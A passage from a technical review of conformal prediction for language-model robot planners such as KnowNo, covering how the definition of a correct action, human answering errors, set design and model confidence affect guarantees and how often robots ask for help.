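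Noorani and colleagues compared their method with conformal language modeling. They added the same fallback label to conformal language modeling and gave both methods the same average number of samples. On school arithmetic problems with a 95% target, their sets included the label 16% of the time, compared with 70% for conformal language modeling. The gap was smaller on questions about dates with a 70% target (25% against 32%). The experiments used small or older open models, and stronger models would probably need the label less often.

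### Three meanings of "correct"

All these methods depend on a person or program deciding which options are correct. Suppose a user says "bring me a cola", and the model gives the Coke a confidence of 0.70 and the Pepsi 0.22. The user was thinking of a Pepsi but would be happy with either.

| What counts as correct | Correct option | Nonconformity score | What the set must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
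| The person's private intention | Pepsi | 0.78 | The Pepsi |
| Any acceptable action | Coke or Pepsi | 0.30 | At least one of the two |
| Every plausible action | Coke and Pepsi | 0.78 | Both |

Higher nonconformity scores in calibration lower the confidence cut-off, which leads to larger sets and more questions. Accepting more actions as correct can lower those scores, so a builder can make the robot ask less often just by loosening the definition of correct. The coverage figure stays at, say, 85%, but it now refers to sets that contain an action correct under the looser definition.

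When several actions are acceptable, Ren and colleagues use the acceptable option with the highest model confidence as the label. Here, that is the Coke, with a score of 0.30. If any acceptable option passes the cut-off, this one does too, so the set contains the label exactly when it contains at least one acceptable option. They apply the same rule to every scenario, so the scenarios remain exchangeable and the usual proof applies.

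In tasks with several steps, the acceptable actions at one step depend on what the robot did before. A robot that has to pick up three blocks in any order has six acceptable sequences. Calibration follows only one of them, taking the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step. When the robot asks for help, it lists its options in order of confidence, and the person has to choose the first acceptable one. Otherwise the task would take a sequence that calibration didn't follow.

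The office-kitchen experiment used two of these definitions. For "bring me a cola", either the Coke or the Pepsi counted as correct. For "put the Coke in the drawer", only one drawer counted, which was chosen at random as the person's private goal. This is sensible if the person cares which drawer is used but not which cola they get, and that is a judgement about people's preferences. For "something to drink", bottled tea, a Red Bull or a Pepsi counted as correct, and KnowNo kept only the tea and acted without asking, though someone avoiding caffeine might have preferred to be asked. If any snack counts as correct for "bring me a snack", so does an energy bar with nuts, even when the person has a nut allergy.

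Automatic labels can be looser still. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if it scored at least 0.35 against a human-written one on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. By that standard, "put the metal bowl in the microwave" would match "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", since six of the seven words are the same. Xu and colleagues warn that such loose criteria can let through incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the link between the guarantee and real correctness.

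Calibration labels that are too strict are safer than ones that are too lenient. Quach and colleagues prove that if every answer accepted in calibration is truly acceptable, the guarantee also holds for true acceptability, even if the labels rejected some good answers. A labeller who isn't sure whether an action is acceptable should therefore mark it as wrong. The planner may then ask more questions, but the guarantee still holds.

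### Requiring every plausible action

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses the strictest definition in the table. Its nonconformity score is one minus the lowest confidence that the model assigns to any suitable option at any step, so a single suitable option with low confidence makes the score high. The prediction set then contains all the suitable options with probability at least 1−ε.

If the set contains every suitable option and has only one member, the instruction had only one suitable reading. When a robot acts without asking on an ambiguous instruction, its set has therefore missed at least one suitable option, and calibration counts this as an error even if the robot guesses what the person wanted. KnowNo's lucky guess about the Coke and the top drawer would have counted as an error here. At most a share ε of all tasks can involve such guesses. The drawback is that the robot also asks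 when the person doesn't care which option it picks, as with the two colas.

KnowNo's model writes down actions that sound reasonable, and the theorem assumes that the robot can perform them. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the options come instead from the robot's low-level controller, which proposes ten movements. A learned simulator (a world model) predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The program merges matching descriptions and adds "none of the above". A second vision-language model then gives each option a probability, and the calibrated cut-off determines which ones stay. Here, "none of the above" means that none of the proposed movements would do what the person wants.

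The robot's response depends on the set:

- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If the set has more than one option, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks its options again.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls. It later uses the person's corrections to train an addition to its controller.

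The last rule fills the gap in KnowNo, where the same set would have left the robot with nothing to do.

Models tend to be overconfident when every proposal looks alike. Suppose a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements end in the right-hand hole. A model asked directly will probably pick that hole. The study therefore has the model first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options separately under each one:

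P(option) = sum over possible intentions of P(option, given the intention) × P(intention).

If the model assigns a 20% probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" receives about 20%, because none of the movements reaches the left-hand hole. In nearly all the ambiguous calibration cases, this method gave both valid options a probability of at least 30%.

The calibration set had 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and the test set had 40. The coverage target was 85%. The tasks were placing a cup in one of two bins and a block in one of two holes, plus a simulated task with a nut and a peg. This way of computing confidence reached the coverage target with fewer questions than having the model reason step by step or state its confidence.

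The lists were often incomplete. With the real robot, none of the ten listed movements would have carried out a clear placing instruction in 10 of 40 calibration cases and 5 of 20 test cases. Without a "none of the above" option, coverage across all these placing cases could not have exceeded 75%.

For the cup task, the study reports what happened in 20 trials with ambiguous instructions.

| Robot | Succeeded | Carried out a movement that failed |
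|---|---|---|
| Chooses a movement without calibration | 10 | 8 |
| Calibrated, asks questions | 13 | 2 |
| Calibrated, asks questions, trained on corrections | 16 | 4 |

In the remaining trials, the robot asked a person to take over. Calibration and questions seem to have prevented many wrong movements. The extra training raised the number of successes, but failed movements also rose from two to four. With only 20 trials, the rise in failures may be chance, but it would also be expected if a more capable robot hands over control less often. With clear instructions, the fully trained robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and its overall success rate was 85%. In simulation, it succeeded in only 70% of trials with clear instructions and 65% of those with ambiguous ones. The study attributes these lower rates to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

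The theorem in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* assumes that the predicted results and their descriptions are accurate. It thus replaces KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out its plans with the assumption that the robot can predict the results of its movements.

### When a correct plan ends badly

In the office kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed. Ren and colleagues attribute this gap to the robot's movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time. If bad plans and failed movements are independent, the expected completion rate is 0.87 × 0.86, or about 75%, close to the measured 76%. The gap was much smaller when a robot arm sorted toy food, because its pick-and-place movement failed only once in 50 trials.

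The guaranteed completion rate is the coverage minus the whole 14% failure rate, so 85% coverage guarantees only 71% completion. To guarantee 85% completion with the same robot, the builder would need 99% coverage. At KnowNo's level of confidence in the calibration set, that requires at least 459 calibration scenarios. With only 400, the robot would have to ask for help every time.

For harder kitchen tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the robot followed a scripted motion and received the locations of the objects in advance, which is help a household robot would not have.

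Planning can also go wrong before the model has written any options, because KnowNo's model works only from a text description of the kitchen, which comes from an object detector or from someone who already knows what is there. If the detector misses the metal bowl, "put the bowl in the microwave" seems unambiguous. The model then gives the plastic bowl high confidence, and the robot doesn't ask for help, even if the person meant the metal one.

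Whether the guarantee covers the object detector's mistakes depends on the calibration data. If the same detector described the calibration scenes and the labels record what people really wanted, a missed object usually leads to a high nonconformity score or to the label "an option not listed here", and coverage still holds on average. If the calibration scenes had perfect descriptions, the robot's real scenes come from a different distribution and the guarantee doesn't apply. In the toy-food experiment, the detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene, and their results apply to tables without that combination.

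Accurate labels don't help with a danger that nobody has noticed. Suppose there is a metal spoon in the plastic bowl, but the person hasn't seen it and the detector hasn't detected it. The person wants the bowl in the microwave, and the robot puts it there. This counts as a success because it matches the label, even though the spoon could cause sparks.

A clear instruction can also be unsafe. When an instruction has one dangerous reading and one safe one, as with "the bowl", a question can prevent harm. But "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" has only one reading, so the metal bowl is the correct option whether correctness is defined by the user's private intention, by which readings are acceptable or by which are plausible. A good language model will give that option high confidence, the prediction set will contain nothing else, and the robot will microwave the metal bowl without asking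 for help.

The builder could tell labellers to mark "an option not listed here" as correct whenever an instruction is dangerous, so that the robot stops and asks. But if such instructions make up 2% of requests and the allowed error rate ε is 5%, the robot can obey every one of them and still meet its coverage target. Conformal risk control labels harm separately from correctness.

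## What the person answering must get right

The completion theorem assumes that the person always picks the correct option or, if the set doesn't contain it, stops the robot. Ren and colleagues list this assumption of faithful help among KnowNo's limitations, and their experiments also depend on it. But a person can misread a list, answer while doing something else, or not know which option is right.

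### What wrong answers cost

Let h be the share of tasks in which the robot asks, and r the share of its questions that the person answers wrongly. A task now fails if the set lacks the correct option, or if the set contains it and the person answers wrongly. The first happens in at most a share ε of tasks and the second in at most a share hr, so

completion rate ≥ 1 − ε − hr.

With ε = 0.15, a help rate of 0.7 and r = 0.05, the robot completes at least 1 − 0.15 − 0.035 = 81.5% of tasks, provided it can carry out what it chooses. This is the worst case, in which every wrong answer is about a set that contains the correct option. The table shows how the completion rate depends on how many of the wrong answers are about such sets when coverage is exactly 85%.

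| Where the wrong answers fall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Only on sets that contain the correct option | 81.5% |
| Equally often on both kinds of set, with 85% of the sets shown containing the correct option | 82.0% |
| Only on sets that lack the correct option | 85.0% |

The error in the last row may be the most dangerous. In 3.5% of all tasks, the person should have stopped the robot but approved a wrong action instead. These errors don't change the completion rate because the tasks would have failed anyway.

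A builder can compensate for wrong answers by choosing a smaller ε. If r is 5%, setting ε to 10% guarantees at least 85% completion at any help rate, because hr can't exceed 5%. But the builder has to measure r, and a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If people answer five of 100 test questions wrongly, the 95% upper confidence bound on r is about 10.2%. With r at that bound, ε at 15% and a help rate of 70%, the builder can count on only about 78% completion.

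In tasks with several decisions, the loss is at most r times the average number of questions per episode. The robot arm that sorted toy food asked for help at 58% of its steps, or about 1.7 times per three-step episode. If r were 5%, its 75% guarantee would fall to about 66%.

### How well people choose from a set

KnowNo assumed correct answers in its experiments, so they can't be used to estimate r. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people used prediction sets to help them classify images or text, not to supervise a robot.

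Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. For each of three tasks, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set, whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of set had about the same coverage, and people could choose a label outside the set.

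| Task | Conformal sets with the correct label | Gain over no help | Gain over three fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds | 94.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 91.8% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence | 98.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people in the same group. All six were statistically significant. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

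Even with this help, people often chose a wrong label when the set contained the correct one. On the emotion task, the conformal sets contained the correct label 91.8% of the time, but people were right only 59.1% of the time, so they missed a correct label in the set in about a third of cases. If r were that high in the example above, the guaranteed completion rate would be about 62%.

That is probably far too pessimistic for someone who has just asked for the plastic bowl, because they know which bowl they meant. The participants had to guess the emotion in a stranger's comment. The result is more relevant to a remote operator who answers for many households and has to guess what each owner wants.

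In another respect, the trial overstates how much prediction sets would help a robot's user. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, but KnowNo acts without asking when only one option remains, so its user sees mainly larger sets. Accuracy fell as the sets grew, partly because the cases with larger sets were harder even for people without help. When Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 more people larger sets for the emotion task (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49), accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%, a difference they did not test for significance. A poor model can also mislead people. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and buckets.

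The theorem also assumes that people notice when the correct option is missing. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. In a strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In a lenient version, they could also choose "Other", much like KnowNo's "an option not listed here", and then pick any label.

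People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive coverage level. In the lenient version, they sometimes found the correct label when the set lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained it. A robot still shouldn't use the strict version, because when the set lacks the correct option, the user would have to approve a wrong action rather than just mislabel an image.

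Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the strict design in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* and tested it only on simulated experts. They point out that smaller sets make the choice easier but omit the correct label more often, so the best coverage level depends on the people who use the sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore searched for the level at which real people were most accurate. They assumed that someone who picks the correct label from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, so one answer is evidence about many coverage levels.

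A robot builder could similarly choose the cut-off that gives the highest completion rate in trials with real users. The ordinary coverage guarantee holds only if the target is fixed independently of the calibration set, so the trials would need scenarios separate from those used for calibration.

In one study of actions rather than labels, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people played a game where they fought a wildfire by choosing which burning tiles of a forest map to treat. They made better decisions when AI narrowed their choices. This is closer to supervising a robot because each move affects the next, but the players were looking for good moves rather than telling a robot what they wanted.

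### When the set causes the error

A set can also lead someone to an error they would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and study it for the strict version. "Harm" here means any such error, whatever its consequences.

They assume that removing wrong labels from a set never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. A set that contains the correct label then can't cause harm, while a set that lacks it harms everyone who would have been right alone. So

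rate of counterfactual harm = P(the person is right alone and the set lacks the correct label).

The builder can estimate the rate of harm from answers that people give without sets. Suppose people alone are right on 760 of 1,000 images, and the sets lack the correct label for 50 images, including 30 that people alone get right. The rate of harm is then 3%. The sets may still raise overall accuracy by helping with some of the 240 images that people alone get wrong.

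No experiment can confirm the assumption, because it compares a person's answer with the one they would have given under other conditions. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, that people are on average at least as likely to answer correctly when a set containing the correct label is smaller. This allows a set to help some people and confuse others, so it gives only a range for the rate. The lower end is still 3%. The upper end adds the 220 of the 1,000 images that people alone get wrong and whose set contains the correct label, so the rate could be as high as 25%. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the range was often wide in their data.

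The study used the noisy-image answers from the 2,751 people and another dataset of answers from 145 people working alone. Under the stronger assumption, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate systems also exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a builder had to accept lower accuracy to meet that limit.

A KnowNo user can avoid this kind of harm by refusing the options offered. If they want the plastic bowl and the robot offers only the metal bowl and a glass jug, they can stop it. But they may assume the robot has a reason for leaving out the plastic bowl, and settle for the jug.

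### Turning a set into a question

People usually see a question in ordinary language rather than the prediction set's list of letters. When the toy-food robot's set contained two options for which plate to use for the peanut butter, simple rules could turn them into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the office kitchen and the two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues had a language model write the question from the set.

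The coverage guarantee applies only to the prediction set, and the question put to the person may leave out some of the set's options. If the set contains the plastic bowl, the metal bowl and "an option not listed here", a model might write "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" Someone who wants the glass jug then has no obvious way to say so, even though the set included the correct option. The robot also has to match the reply to an option, and "the grey one" may fit both bowls. Reading out every option shows the person that they can ask for something else, but makes the question longer.

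Irrelevant options waste time and can also make people less accurate. When people labelled noisy images, they made more mistakes if the set contained more wrong labels, except on the easiest images. Unsafe options are worse because an inattentive person could choose one. Many of KnowNo's sets in safety-critical kitchen scenarios contained an unsafe option. If a robot asks 700 questions in 1,000 tasks, 300 of those questions include an unsafe option, and people choose it 2% of the time, they will approve six dangerous actions. None of these would count as a coverage miss if the correct option was also in the set.

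People may also take the list as a recommendation, although nobody has checked that the options are safe. The builder could filter out unsafe options before the robot asks, but if that leaves only one option, the robot needs a rule for whether to act or still ask. Filtering also lowers coverage whenever it removes the option the person wanted.

A set without confidence scores doesn't show which option is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set is therefore not well defined, whereas calibrated probabilities would let someone weigh each option's likelihood against its consequences. This matters little to an owner who knows what they want, but a remote operator would need to know how likely each option is.

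### Choosing a series of questions

If there are too many options to list, the robot can narrow them down with several short questions. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, choose each question by how small they expect the prediction set to be after the answer:

1. Before use, the program calibrates a separate threshold for each number of questions asked so far, using randomly generated question-and-answer histories.
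2. For each possible next question, it estimates the average size of the set after the answer, using a few sample cases.
3. It asks the question with the smallest average, adds the answer to the history and repeats.

It stops when its uncertainty estimates vary by less than a chosen tolerance, although ideally it would stop when only one option is expected to remain.

A robot is told to put "the soda" in "the drawer", but there are two sodas and two drawers, and all four readings are equally likely. Asking "Do you mean the Coke in the top drawer?" leaves one reading a quarter of the time and three otherwise, or 2.5 on average. Asking "Which soda?" first is better because it always leaves two, and asking "Which drawer?" then leaves one.

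An older method, information pursuit, chooses the question that most reduces entropy. This measure of uncertainty is computed from the model's own probabilities, which are often unreliable. When Chan and colleagues had one language model guess which of 20 animals another was thinking of, the entropy estimates hardly changed as the answers came in, while the conformal sets shrank. With free-text answers, the model guessed 83% of the animals after an average of 10.6 questions using the conformal method, compared with 65% after 10.0 using information pursuit. The conformal method did worse with yes-or-no answers, at 37%, while a method that plans several questions ahead reached 57% with 13.6 questions.

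The method was also tested on medical exam cases, where one model questioned another that played the patient. It was more accurate than the older method in internal medicine and paediatrics. In neurology, which had only 36 calibration cases, it did about as well as the older method, and its coverage fell short of the target.

Language models gave all the answers in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes. A wrong answer early on can remove the correct option, and later questions may not restore it. If a person has an independent 5% chance of getting each of ten questions wrong, they will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The coverage guarantee is also an average over random histories, not over the histories the method produces by choosing its questions. Chan and colleagues leave control of the final error rate to future work.

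### Frequent questions

Someone who gets questions all day may start approving the first option without reading the rest, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether that happens. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial answered only 50 or 100 test questions each, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the correct answer after every response. They chose from the conformal sets about as often as the stated coverage justified. With photos, for example, they did so 95% of the time when the stated coverage was 94%. With three fixed labels, they relied on the sets slightly too much (97%). A household user has less reason to stay alert and may not find out about a mistake until much later.

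If frequent questions do make people careless, a stricter coverage target can lower the guaranteed completion rate. Suppose lowering ε from 15% to 10% raises the help rate from 70% to 90%. With r at 5%, guaranteed completion rises from 81.5% to 85.5%. But if the extra questions push r above about 9.4%, it falls below the original 81.5%.

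## How often the robot asks, and how this depends on its confidence scores

Two robots with the same coverage target and the same tasks can ask for help at very different rates, depending on how well their confidence scores separate right options from wrong ones. Extra questions are inconvenient, and each one gives the person another chance to answer wrongly.

### Two models with the same coverage

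Suppose a builder labels nine scenarios and sets ε to 0.2. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the cut-off is the second-lowest confidence that the model gave to a correct option. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models.

| | Sharp model | Blurred model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct option in the nine scenarios | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.62, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.08 |
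| Cut-off | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Confidences after "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.88, 0.05, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.21, 0.19, 0.17, 0.14 |
| Options kept | 1 | 4 |

Both robots have exactly 80% coverage. The first puts the plastic bowl in the microwave, while the second asks the person to choose among four options, even though the instruction was clear. The second robot, which uses the blurred model, can act without asking only when four of its five options score below 0.15. The fifth must then score above 0.40, and no correct option scored that high during calibration.

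If a model's confidence is unrelated to which option is correct, the correct option is no more likely to pass the cut-off than any other. Coverage then equals the average share of options the robot keeps. With five options, the robot must keep four on average for 80% coverage and 4.75 for 95% coverage.

A model that is often confidently wrong produces large prediction sets, as does one that spreads its confidence across many options. If the correct option often gets almost no confidence, the cut-off falls to almost zero and nearly every option stays in the set.

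### KnowNo's help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023, mostly with PaLM-2L, a language model now several generations old. A simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions that were vague about names, directions or numbers. They compared three ways of scoring the same options, each with conformal calibration and ε set to 0.15. The percentages are help rates.

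| What is vague | Example | Single letters | Whole sentences | Sentences, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | "Receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Directions | "Next to", when the person wants one particular side | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numbers | "A few blocks" for two or three | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Sentence scores did worst when instructions were vague about numbers, which was also where the options varied most in length. They left an average of 4.06 options in each set, close to the 4.25 that a score unrelated to correctness would leave at 85% coverage. Adjusting for length didn't help, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence scores are also more accurate in the multiple-choice format.

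How often the robot asks also depends on the rule that turns scores into sets. The baseline that adds options until their confidences sum to a target used the same letter scores as KnowNo. To compare the two fairly, Ren and colleagues used simulation to find the target at which this baseline made as many correct plans as KnowNo, then ran both on real robots.

| Task | Correct plans | Help rate, KnowNo | Help rate, summed confidences |
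|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (KnowNo target 75%) | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of episodes | 72% of steps, 100% of episodes |
| Office kitchen (KnowNo target 85%) | 87% | 67% | 81% |

Robots that never asked made correct plans only 41% of the time when sorting food and 62% of the time in the kitchen. The sorting prompt gave them little information, revealing the person's taste for only ten of the 28 toy foods.

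The summing rule makes the robot ask more because it keeps adding options to reach its target, even when none of the remaining ones is plausible. Suppose the target is 76% and the model gives its top option 0.72 and the other four 0.07 each. The top option falls short of the target, so the rule adds an option with a confidence of 0.07 and the robot asks. With a single cut-off of 0.18, the robot would act. The baseline also benefited from the search for a target that matched KnowNo. In the sorting task, that nominal target was only 58%. With a nominal target of 75%, which a builder would naturally choose, the robot asked at 87% of steps.

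Changing the language model in the kitchen task barely affected the share of correct plans, but the robot asked for help much more often with GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain letters.

| Model | Correct plans | Average options in the set | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, trained to follow instructions | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

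With the instruction-trained PaLM-2L, the prediction sets were much smaller than with the original, but the robot asked for help just as often. Instruction training mainly reduced the number of sets with three or four options, and the robot still asks when a set shrinks from four options to two.

### Small sets and few questions

A planner that minimises the average number of options may therefore ask more often than it needs to. Suppose a robot receives two kinds of instruction equally often, and that the model's confidences are the true probabilities:

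- After a fairly clear instruction, they are 0.80, 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01.
- After a vague one, they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

| | Ordinary cut-off of 0.15 | One option or all five |
|---|---|---|
| Options kept, clear instruction | 2 | 1 |
| Options kept, vague instruction | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 90% | (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 90% |
| Average options | 2.5 | 3 |
| Help rate | 100% | 50% |

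Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a nonconformity score that moves ordinary sets towards the last column. They start from the goal of minimising

P(more than one option) + λ × (average number of options),

subject to the coverage target. The weight λ expresses how much the builder minds long lists compared with questions. For a single case, keeping one option costs λ, and keeping k options costs 1 + λk if k is at least two. The extra 1 is the cost of having to ask at all.

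The method then gives coverage a weight η, and the robot enlarges a set only if η times the added probability exceeds the added penalty. With λ = 0.1, going from one option to all five after the vague instruction adds 0.60 to the probability and 1.4 to the penalty, so the robot does it once η exceeds about 2.3. After the clear instruction, the best extension adds two options, which raise the probability by only 0.18 and the penalty by 1.2, so η has to exceed about 6.7. When η is between about 2.3 and 6.7, the robot asks about the vague instruction and acts on the clear one.

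Calibration sets the threshold for new cases to the usual k-th smallest nonconformity score, where a calibration scenario's score is the lowest threshold at which its set includes the correct option. Because λ and the formula are fixed beforehand, the coverage proof still applies even if the model's confidences are wrong.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban tested the score on image classification and on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the MMLU questions by letter. The MMLU results below are for a 95% target, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

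| Score | Sets with more than one option | Average options |
|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence, as in KnowNo | 67.5% | 2.43 |
| Singleton-optimised, with λ tuned on separate data | 58.7% | 2.48 |
| Singleton-optimised, with λ = 0 | 54.4% | 2.63 |

With λ = 0, there is no penalty for larger sets, so each set contains either only the top option or every option. This is impractical for classifying images with 1,000 possible labels, where one model's sets averaged about 249 labels. It might be workable for a robot with five options, but whenever the robot asked for help, its user would have to read all five, including any unsafe ones.

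The version with λ = 0 also makes every miss a singleton, because a full set can't lack the correct option. The robot then carries out a wrong action that nobody approved. With ordinary sets, some misses have several options, and a person who sees them can stop the robot. A robot that switches to this score may therefore ask fewer questions but take more wrong actions at the same coverage. If wrong actions are dangerous, asking fewer questions may not justify the switch.

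### Training the planner to ask less

A builder who can retrain the model can improve the confidences themselves. *CoFineLLM* does this for its grid-world planner, which uses a small language model called Gemma3-1B, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. Let p be the model's confidence in the correct action, r its confidence in the strongest wrong action and c the current cut-off. The loss for one step is

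−log p + λ × (r − c) if both p and r are above c, and −log p otherwise.

(This λ is separate from the one in the singleton-optimised score.) The first, ordinary term raises confidence in the correct action. The penalty applies only when the set contains both the correct action and a rival, which is when a question could have been avoided. With c = 0.20, p = 0.65 and r = 0.30, the penalty is 0.10λ, and it disappears once r falls to 0.20. If p is below the cut-off, only the ordinary term applies, so training raises p to the cut-off before it penalises the rival. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the abrupt condition on p so that the training algorithm can follow its slope.

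The cut-off depends on the model, so the program recalculates it from a calibration set at regular intervals during training. Because this set influences the model, the builder should set the final cut-off with fresh scenarios after training to keep the coverage guarantee.

An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, failed completely on this task, and the robot went on asking at every step. This loss rewards small sets that include the correct label but has no ordinary loss term. The untrained Gemma model was confidently wrong, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the model hardly changed the loss, and the gradient was too small for training to work.

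The table compares ordinary training with CoFineLLM's loss. Both models trained on 4,000 tasks, and CoFineLLM used a 95% target during training.

| Coverage target in use | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Episodes without a question, ordinary training | Episodes without a question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
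| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which reduced the help rate from 100% to 12.7% of steps at the 95% target. The penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. At the 96% target, it made almost no difference to the share of episodes without a question, so it probably won't help much when the target is very strict. Both trained models completed 98.7% of episodes correctly at the 95% target, which suggests that the cut-off was lower than it had to be and that some of the remaining questions were unnecessary.

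### Asking other robots first

In Wang, He and Kantaros's multi-robot planner, an unsure robot first has the whole team choose again in a new order. It asks a person only after a set number of failed attempts.

In one example, three robots had to fetch several things, including a bottle of water from a closed fridge. Robot 1 chose first, and its prediction set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When the order was changed so that robot 2 chose first, robot 2's set contained only going to the fridge. A single reordering removed the uncertainty in two of the five scenarios tested.

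It isn't clear that the team gained any information. All the robots used the same language model and the same description of the scene, and the main change to the prompt was which robot had to choose. The uncertainty may have disappeared because the model is sensitive to small changes in its prompt. Help from another robot is also useless when the instruction itself is ambiguous, because that robot has no information about which bowl the person means.

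The planner's main tests didn't use the feature, so their help rates count only questions to people. At a 90% target, the robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions using GPT-3.5, 8.9% using Llama 3-8b and 25% using the older Llama 2-7b. They also asked far fewer questions when the planner chose each robot's action separately than when it made a single choice among joint actions. Two robots with 28 possible actions each have 784 joint actions.

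| Model and target | Help rate, separate choices | Help rate, joint choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8b, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3-8b, 90% | 8% | 30% |
| Llama 2-7b, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2-7b, 90% | 29% | 88% |

Other robots are more useful when they can see something that the unsure robot can't. In *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two robots explore different parts of a simulated house to answer questions such as where someone left a cushion. When one robot sees an object, a language model judges whether the object is relevant to the other robot's search, and the first robot sends a message only if the model's confidence passes a calibrated threshold.

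Without the filter, robots sent every message the model rated as relevant and did about as well as robots that never communicated, because misleading messages directed them to the wrong rooms. With the filter, they finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 seconds for a simpler exploration method without messages. But the filter's threshold is the 60th percentile of the calibration confidences for one kind of message and the 82nd for another, so it discards most candidates. KnowNo's threshold is instead meant to keep nearly every correct option. A team that used a filter as strict as the message filter to interpret an ambiguous instruction could easily discard the correct interpretation.

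### Models without token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3-8B, because their method needs probabilities that closed models such as GPT-4V did not provide. Ren and colleagues' baselines include three methods that don't use these probabilities.

One method had the model answer the multiple-choice question 20 times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt, and used each letter's share of the answers as the confidence in that letter. This worked well at lenient targets, where the robot succeeded often and asked few questions. But it takes 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the correct letter.

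Ren and colleagues combined these shares with the summing rule and left conformal calibration for future work. Calibration would make the prediction sets valid, but it could include an option with no votes only by keeping every option. Suppose the correct letter gets no votes in 32 of 400 calibration scenarios, which gives those 32 the highest possible nonconformity score. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 361st smallest score, which is lower than the score of those 32. For 95%, the threshold is the 381st smallest, which is one of the 32, so the cut-off for vote share drops to zero and the robot keeps every option in every task. Shares out of 20 also produce many ties, which can push coverage above the target and make the robot ask more often.

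In the second baseline, the model wrote out the prediction set itself. This method performed worst, with only 35% success when directions were vague. In the third, the model labeled its own plan "certain" or "uncertain". This did well at some success rates, but the robot had no set of options to show when it asked for help.

These results may not carry over to current models, which are far more capable. If the robot is calibrated on the model's stated percentages and these are always 95%, they don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, so the robot will ask many questions.

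### Robots that produce movements instead of options

Some robots have no list of options to score. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, often written as a long string of tokens that stand for small motions. Few of these tokens mean anything on their own. Errors also tend to build up gradually, for example when a gripper drifts away from a carrot, so there may be no single wrong choice to ask about.

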